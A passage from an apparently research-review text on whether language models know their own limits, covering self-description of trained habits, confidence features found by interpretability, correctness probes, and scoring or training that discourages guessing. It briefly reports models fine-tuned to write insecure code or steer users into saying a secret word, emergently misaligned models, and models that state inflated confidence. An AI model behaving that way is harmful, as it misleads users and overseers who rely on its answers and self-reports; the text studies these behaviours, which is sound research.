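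Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, and another learned to write insecure code. Others learned to steer a user into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" In models with a very small change to a single layer of the network, responses reflected the habit 100% of the time for gambling, 85% for insecure code, 66% for "ring" and 56% for "spring".

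In their replication, Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced most of the effect by adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vectors for gambling and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and applying one in place of the other produced matching self-descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. These results suggest that a push towards risk could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers. The description would still be true and would depend on the particular model, but it would not come from a general ability to inspect itself.

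Another experiment shows that models' descriptions of themselves can change when their behavior does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful through extra training described themselves as more harmful. Their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer.

A model can acquire a habit and become worse at reporting it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes training a model to leave certain ingredients out of its dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but when asked to list its constraints, the model named an average of 0.16 out of five, down from 0.48 before training. Its verbal self-reports still predicted better than a probe did which ingredients it would avoid, so the failure was specific to listing the constraints on request.

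A model's habits may also be easier for it to describe than its abilities. A preference for gambles is a tendency in its outputs that can show in a single answer, whereas a score of 52% on visual mathematics questions depends on many answers and whether each was correct. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest a similar distinction in *Strangers to Themselves*. In their view, training can connect a model's description to a property present while it produces one response, but no single response contains a rate of behaviour across many situations.

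### Where the picture may come from

Variengien proposes that models' views of themselves come more from what people wrote about earlier models than from the models' own behaviour. Developers train a model on millions of attempts at hard tasks. This training adjusts the numbers inside the network to make successful behaviour more likely, but it does not necessarily leave a record of which tasks the model solved. The model is left with the descriptions of AI systems in its training text, all written before it existed.

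If models judge their own abilities by their picture of AI in general, strong models should underrate themselves and weak ones should overrate themselves. The main pattern in both sets of percentages fits this, including the open models' overestimates, which outdated text alone would not predict.

Blandfort and Pawar tested the idea more directly, though mostly on behaviour rather than skill. They measured how 12 models acted in nine evaluations, for example how often each gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, practically none, when the models saw only a description of each situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was higher when the same models made predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and when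 the other models' predictions about themselves were averaged (0.35).

On questions about skill, these models gave higher predictions when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general, so they did not rate themselves below other AI systems. If that also holds for the models that underrate themselves, their low estimates would come from underrating AI systems as a whole, as the outdated-text explanation predicts.

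The experiments on learned habits show that text about other models cannot fully explain models' beliefs about their own abilities. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour also adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed. An alternative explanation for the underestimates is that post-training teaches models to sound modest.

An experiment could test whether models underestimate themselves because their training text describes older, weaker systems or because they were trained to be modest. Researchers could train one copy of a model further on accurate reports about newer, stronger systems, while checking that its own test scores stayed the same. They could improve a second copy's skills through practice on tasks, without adding any text about AI. If outdated text is the cause, the first copy's estimate of its own abilities should rise and the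 second's should barely change. If trained modesty is the cause, both estimates should stay low.

Kim and Moon have run an experiment similar to the first half of this one. They trained three models to predict their own accuracy on various visual skills, then tested them on skills left out of the training. Before training, the models' estimates were 13 to 16 points too high. Training on their own past scores brought the estimates within about two points of their actual accuracy. When two of the models were trained on a weaker model's scores instead, they rated themselves 7.5 and 9 points too low. The models' overall estimates thus followed whichever scores the researchers supplied. However, these models were trained on numbers, and ordinary prose about older models may have a weaker effect.

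Training models on their own scores did not teach them which unseen skills they were weak at. They picked the skill they were better at from a pair in only 48% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and training on another model's scores worked about as well.

Kim and Moon also gave models a written record in place of the missing memory. With 15 past answers per skill, each marked right or wrong, the average error in the open models' predictions fell from 22 points to 12. Without the marks, it fell only to 19, so models could hardly judge from their own work how well they had done.

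A model's own answers do, however, carry some information about its particular weaknesses that its descriptions of itself leave out. Kim and Moon had models answer five unmarked questions of each kind and averaged the probability each model gave to its own answers. They then checked whether this average showed where a model was stronger or weaker than the other models' scores would suggest. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the predictions models made beforehand and 0.13 for the confidence they stated after answering.

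### Overrating a task, underrating ability

Models usually overestimate their chance of completing a given task. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, that models attempt questions they cannot solve. Recent models also underrate their general ability. These errors are compatible because a model can misjudge the difficulty of a task separately from how it compares with other systems. A runner may wrongly believe that most of the club is faster and still expect to finish a hilly course in 40 minutes when it will take 50. Similarly, a model can place itself too low on an index of AI systems and still underestimate how hard it is to repair a large program.

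Whether a model looks overconfident also depends on the difficulty of the test. A model that always predicted a 75% chance of success would look overconfident on software repairs, where agents solved about a third of the tasks or fewer, and underconfident on the exams, where the strong models answered nine in ten questions correctly.

Overrating and underrating each occur with more than one kind of question. Most of the open vision-language models overrated their general skills, while Qian and colleagues found that most of the leading models tested claimed to know fewer individual facts than they actually did.

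The two estimates may also be based on different information. A request to fix a particular fault contains details that can make a solution seem achievable, whereas a question about general ability gives a model little to use except what it has read about AI. To find out, researchers could give one model a set of tasks, ask for its chance of solving each one, and separately ask what share of the whole set it would solve. The average of the separate chances should equal the predicted share. If the average were 85% and the predicted share 60%, the estimates would conflict even though they covered the same tasks, so differences in difficulty or in the choice of scale could not explain the gap.

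## What inside a model produces its confidence?

Comparing a model's confidence estimates with its results shows how accurate the estimates are, but not how the model arrived at them. To find that out, researchers examine the numbers the model computes between reading a question and answering it.

### Reading internal activity and changing it

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers train a probe for correctness to find the combination of these numbers that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

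Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from the bones in an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use those bones to answer when someone asks how old they are.

To find out what a model uses to produce its confidence, researchers change its internal activity and check whether its behaviour also changes. They can add a steering vector, copy in activity from a different question, or prevent one token from drawing on another. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used both probes and interventions on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe could read confidence from the activity at many points in the prompt, but changing the activity at some of those points had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

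### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, comes to answer or decline a question about a person. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sport or a US state. For a given question, they worked out which features strengthened or weakened which others, then tested the result by changing activity inside the original model.

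One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, but when it only had to complete the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the question in a conversation, it apologised and wrote that it had no definite record of such a person.

The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen them. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh these, so the model declines to answer.

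The model declines to answer by default unless it recognises something in the question. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate others that represent familiar names and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method worked for about a quarter of the prompts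 they tried, and they chose their cases from those.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

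A similar misfire might explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai. Kalai is a published researcher, so his name may be familiar enough to suppress the model's tendency to decline to answer, even though it can't reproduce the date. This is only a guess, since the birthday test did not involve examining the model's internals.

### Familiar names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They then searched for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

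The best features worked for all four kinds of name and lay in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and another responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented film called *20 Angry Men*.

Turning up the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Removing the feature's influence from the whole network made the model decline far less often. Turning up the known-name feature had a weaker effect, but it led the model to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, an invented player, instead of declining. Random features served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as large as the model's own activity at those layers.

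Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained-only version of Gemma, and the same features controlled when the chat version declined to answer. Apparently, pretraining taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training connected that distinction to declining.

The features had much less influence on what the model said about its knowledge. The model leaned towards "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", or the same question about other unknown names, and changing the features shifted this only slightly. A signal that strongly affects whether a model declines to answer may therefore barely affect what it says when asked directly what it knows.

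A model can also be familiar with a name and still give a wrong answer about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up in several languages, reports that in Arabic the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the familiar-name features still affected this answer, even though it was wrong.

### Recognising a name without looking inward

The familiar-name mechanism can sort names into known and unknown without the model searching its memory or observing its own activity. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the part that decides whether a name is known appears to work separately from the part that retrieves facts about it. Similarly, a receptionist with a list of clients can tell a client from a stranger without opening anyone's file.

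The Karpathy error fits this description, because the name was on the list but the file did not contain the right paper. Another of Ferrando and colleagues' results also fits. Turning up the unknown-name feature made later parts of the network draw less on the name, which interferes with retrieving facts about it. In that experiment, the familiarity signal affected retrieval rather than reflecting its outcome.

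The mechanism can still give a model some self-knowledge, because which names are familiar depends on what that model was trained on. This requires a record of familiarity, but the model doesn't need to be able to inspect its own thinking.

### Errors that a probe can detect

Recognising a name is weak evidence that a particular answer is right, so other researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. The best-known results are in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which tested small models from Mistral and Meta that are now well out of date. It found that information about correctness was concentrated in the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

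The table compares the AUROC of three methods applied to those tokens, including P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer. In Winobias, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model and test | Probe | Lowest token score in the answer | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
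| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pronouns | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. Even at the end of the question, before the model had answered, a probe scored 0.76 on trivia for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. Each score was slightly better than that of the same model's P(True) judgement of its finished answer.

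Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. In those cases, the model's internal activity contained information that could have improved its answers, but its usual way of choosing tokens did not use that information.

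The gap is even wider when a model has to state its confidence as a number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### How a model arrives at the number it states

A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could do so while answering and store the result. Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities with a prompt that contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. A model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break cannot reflect the later request.

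Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" vector at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same kind of change worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the model stores a judgement at the line break and retrieves it later. Changing the activity at the token just after the line break had no effect.

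The activity at the line break might have represented the answer itself instead of confidence in it. To check, the researchers copied activity from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activity between two questions the model was sure about had much less effect.

They also traced the route by blocking connections between tokens in a shorter prompt. Blocking the final colon's connections to the question or the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking its connection to the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings still stayed the same, so the line break is not the only route. The researchers consider stored confidence the main mechanism in these tests, but not the only one.

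The stored judgement contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together accounted for 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activity at the line break accounted for 38%. But the additional information did not make Gemma's stated confidence better at detecting errors than the average token probability (AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75).

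Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion parameters each), that make stated confidence too high. After a model gave a wrong answer, they replaced it with the right one and asked for its confidence again. In some cases the model was much less confident in the right answer than it had been in the wrong one. The researchers used these cases to trace which connections raised the confidence rating. Cutting 3,000 connections, fewer than 1% of the total, removed about three quarters of the models' preference for high ratings over low ones.

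Adjusting ten of the components that help produce Llama's confidence ratings cut its ECE on questions about obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.02. Some of that gain probably came from lowering every rating. A gentler adjustment left the ECE at 0.06 but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. When calibration improves but the Brier score gets worse, the ratings probably separate right answers from wrong ones less well. The components may control how high the ratings are overall more than which answers get higher ones.

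*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a finding by Miao and Ungar that would explain how a model's stated confidence can differ from its internal signal for how likely an answer is to be right. They found that the network represents the two along perpendicular directions, so a model can raise its stated confidence without any change in the signal about correctness.

### From confidence to declining

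Internal confidence can also affect whether a model declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. The second time, they told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

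When GPT-4o was allowed to decline questions, it declined 57% of them. The probability it had given its original answer predicted which ones it would decline much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. But GPT-4o used this information inefficiently. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so if it had answered only the 43% of questions with the highest probabilities, it should have got roughly nine in ten right. It was right on 69% of the questions it answered, up from 64% when it had to answer everything.

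The researchers changed the internal signal directly in Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions at the strongest "low confidence" setting and 7% at the strongest "high confidence" setting. This is good evidence that the signal affects the decision, but it may not be purely a confidence signal. The researchers built the vector they used by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with questions where it did not, so the vector may also push the model directly towards or away from declining. The model was also only slightly more accurate on the questions it still answered at the low setting, getting 59% right compared with 54% at the high setting.

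In all four models, a separately stated confidence rating helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities. Yet the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Declining therefore seems to depend partly on a judgement that is not very accurate. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a related separation in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activity represents a question's answerability separately from the model's tendency to decline.

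### Do correctness probes work on other subjects?

If a model had one general signal for "this answer is wrong", a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Cho, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They showed each model a question followed by a right or wrong answer and trained a probe on the activity at the last token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97.

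When the researchers applied probes trained on TruthfulQA to science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, the average scores for eight of the models fell to between 0.39 and 0.66, which is close to chance. On HaluEval, a test with a different structure, the probes scored below chance, so they tended to rate wrong answers higher than right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, which shows that the information was there but in a different direction. Training probes on several datasets at once raised the scores on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five models trained to follow instructions.

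Orgad and colleagues also found that token probabilities could match most of the apparent transfer between tasks, except between tasks that required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimates had a similar weakness.

How well probes transfer to other datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with always guessing the more common outcome. Probes for a Llama model were more accurate by an average of 19 percentage points on their own datasets and 15 points on others. Probes for a Gemma model had a larger advantage on some of their own datasets, but on other datasets they were less accurate on average than guessing the more common outcome. The study suggests that Llama's post-training, which included a stage for factual accuracy and declining to answer, may have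 given it a more general signal.

### Does the model make the judgement, or does the probe?

Orgad and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that a model can encode the right answer while producing a wrong one. If so, the model has a usable signal that its output doesn't reflect. Alternatively, the model's internal activity may contain many facts about the question and the answer, which the probe, trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, combines into a judgement the model never makes.

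*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a clear case for the alternative. A probe read a model's activity over 48 tokens early in its response, before it had stated an answer. Between a right and a wrong response to the same question, the probe rated the right one higher 71% of the time. A simple program using only the words of those tokens did so 76% of the time. Right responses usually took longer to state their answer, and both methods may have picked up early signs of this. When the researchers also accounted for question difficulty, the model's activity added almost nothing to the information in the text.

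The results on misconceptions are harder to interpret. With Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues found that a method based on internal activity scored 0.93 on TruthfulQA while P(True) scored 0.48, but the two did about equally well on three ordinary question sets. If the model has absorbed a misconception, its P(True) judgement will repeat it. The internal method was trained on examples that people had labelled as true or false, an advantage the model lacked. It may have learned what misconceptions tend to look like, which would also explain why such probes transfer badly.

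However, the direction that the TruthfulQA probe found has some influence on what the model writes. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activity one way or the other along that direction moved its error rate between 61% and 52%, while pushing along a random direction changed it by less than one point. Cho and colleagues tested this only on the kind of question they had used to train the probe. If the same push also reduced errors on unrelated subjects, the case that the model has a general signal of its own would be much stronger.

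Interventions confirm that models use internal signals of familiarity and confidence, although neither tracks correctness very closely. Probes track correctness better, but it is often unclear how much of the judgement is the model's own rather than the probe's. A company that wants to catch errors can use a probe either way, provided that it has answers to similar questions already marked right or wrong. The distinction matters more to developers who want the model itself to report its doubts, because if the judgement comes from the probe, the model must first learn to make it too.

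## Can training improve a model's judgement of its limits?

Training might help a model make better use of the information it has about its own errors, either by rewarding it for declining to answer when it is unsure or by teaching it to estimate more accurately how likely it is to be right.

### Tests that reward guessing

A test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that saying "I don't know" is never the best response on such a test, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. If two models know the same facts and only one admits when it is unsure, the one that guesses instead will score higher.

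"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine, including the software repair test SWE-bench, mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses on a ten-point scale, where "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, which came out later, often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. A developer choosing between them by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, the less reliable model.

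More knowledge and better tools will not remove this incentive to guess. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, such as a birthday nobody has published, and a web search can find nothing useful. In those cases, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting not to know.

### Making errors cost something

A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Suppose the tester wants a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold, t. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, then

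expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t, so the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows how the best choice changes with the threshold.

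| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Partial credit for abstaining works equally well. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

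Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT exam once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, heavier penalties favour more cautious models. If the prompt states it, the same model can do well whether the penalty is heavy or light by adjusting how readily it answers. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate than o4-mini but became more accurate than it with open rubrics, so its lower accuracy had come from caution and not from knowing less.

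A simple method reduced errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four also lost some accuracy, so the method would lower their scores on an ordinary leaderboard, but scoring with open rubrics made it worth adopting.

Better scoring changes how a model uses its self-assessment (control), but does not by itself improve the self-assessment (monitoring). Model A in the earlier example gave 60% confidence to every answer. It should answer everything when t is 0.5 and nothing when t is 0.75, so no penalty will get it to decline only its errors.

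### Objections, and who has adopted the idea

One objection is that users sometimes want a model to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that it can be useful for a model to attempt other work it might fail at, such as writing new features for a program. A failed attempt at code may waste only the time it takes to run the tests. Open rubrics can allow for this by setting the penalty at zero, though someone still has to decide what penalty each task should carry.

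Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between uses. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. An answer can be slightly or disastrously wrong, and a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or respond with a clarifying question. Hardly anyone who asks for a birthday will specify a penalty for a wrong answer, so even a model that adjusts perfectly to stated penalties needs a sensible default.

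Developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. It is less clear how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive, because human raters who prefer confident answers could produce the same habit.

Artificial Analysis has adopted one part of the proposal, the penalty. Its AA-Omniscience test subtracts a point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 paper in explaining this choice. But AA-Omniscience is a new test made for the purpose, and Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests will have little influence while the main ones still reward guessing. They want penalties added to existing tests such as SWE-bench.

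Developers can make models more willing to decline to answer. GPT-5-mini is one example, and Google's Gemini 4 models, which have hallucination rates of 4%, are another. Neither shows that a change in scoring was the cause.

### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, whose graphs Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to options A to D matched how often those options were right. The match was visibly worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

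Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities don't match the text. If its high probabilities were all too high, lowering them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct that error. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, scores only what the model outputs. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that picks them in those proportions will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), whereas one that always picks A will be right 60%. A reward for correctness therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%.

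A model can lose calibration in this way and still have the information it had before. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored one such model's calibration by flattening all its probabilities equally. Some loss of calibration is even desirable, because the inequality in the first section implies that a model can avoid errors about facts it could not learn only if its probabilities differ from those of its training text. For example, the model might reply "I don't know" where the text would give a date.

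Training can affect the confidence a model states in words or numbers differently from its token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more accurate than their token probabilities. It also cites AbstentionBench, in which training in reasoning often made models worse at abstaining. Ren and colleagues later found a similar pattern in mathematics, where every reasoning version was worse at recognising its limits.

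### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues tested how ordinary reinforcement learning affects a model's stated confidence, and then changed the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been through pretraining, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. These questions normally require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little information to be sure.

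In the new version, the model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence, q. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while a wrong one given with 90% confidence earns −0.81.

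Without the first term, a model could get a perfect Brier score every time by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With both terms, if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.36, while one that is certain to be wrong has an expected reward of 0, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating that answer's true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for other penalties too, provided they are bounded. A logarithmic penalty fails because it can give an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right a lower expected reward than a deliberately wrong one.

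The table compares the results on HotpotQA with averages over six unfamiliar sets of questions, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. ECE is the calibration error, and lower values are better. The third row adds a second model, trained only to judge the first model's answers.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
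| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more accurate on HotpotQA but made its confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but a model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer and got 63% right would have the same error, with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. On unfamiliar datasets the trained model's accuracy hardly changed, so its calibration got worse.

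The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, whereas the new model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. An error of 0.21 is large, and the model still gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. Its Brier score on these questions was also 0.21. A forecaster who knew only the model's success rate on each set would score 0.25 or better, so the model's confidence added little information beyond that rate. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that much overconfidence remains. They tested a single model with 7 billion parameters, so the method's effect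 on a leading model is unknown.

### Matching stated confidence to internal confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aimed instead to make a model's stated confidence match its internal confidence, which they call faithful calibration. They estimated internal confidence by sampling several responses and checking how consistent the responses were.

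A model can be faithful without being accurate. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample and claims to be 98% sure, its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, but the answer is wrong. Model A, which always states 60% confidence, is perfectly calibrated, but it would be unfaithful if its samples agreed completely on some questions and varied widely on others. Faithfulness lets a user know when an answer is close to random, which fluent wording would otherwise hide.

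In the training, a model attached a confidence score to every sentence of its response. Software then worked out the share of sentences whose score was close to the internal confidence, while the model separately predicted what that share would be. Write F for the actual share and G for the prediction. Then

Z = 1 − (G − F)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplied the faithfulness part of the reward by 1 + Z, where Z was higher the more accurately the model predicted its own faithfulness. If three of four sentences were faithful and the model predicted 0.75, Z would be 1 and this part of the reward would double. If the model predicted 0, Z would be about 0.44. Other parts of the reward covered correctness, ordinary calibration and format.

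The researchers trained each model on 2,000 questions from one trivia set and tested it on ten question sets, including mathematics. Faithfulness in the table is the paper's own measure, on which 1 is perfect. The Brier score compares the model's internal confidence with whether its answer was right.

| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
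| with training, without Z | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| with training and Z | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| with training, without Z | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| with training and Z | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |

Both small models ended up expressing their uncertainty more faithfully than GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though those two had a prompt designed to make them do this. Rewarding self-prediction mattered most for Qwen, which became more faithful on all ten sets when training included that reward. Without it, Qwen improved on the trivia used for training but became less faithful on several other sets.

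Adding Z made Llama more faithful, but its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26. Always predicting Llama's average success rate would have scored 0.24 or better. Llama had learned to report its internal confidence well, but that confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right. Liu and colleagues describe the tension between faithfulness and accuracy as inherent and say that which matters more depends on the application.

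### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The obvious way to teach a model to judge when its answers are right is to train it on its own record of right and wrong answers. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) did this with ten small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and investigated what the models had learned.

The study used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. It trained the models to estimate, before answering each question, the probability they would give to the right option. The training left out whole topics. For example, models trained on medical questions saw no ophthalmology questions until the test.

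Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions.

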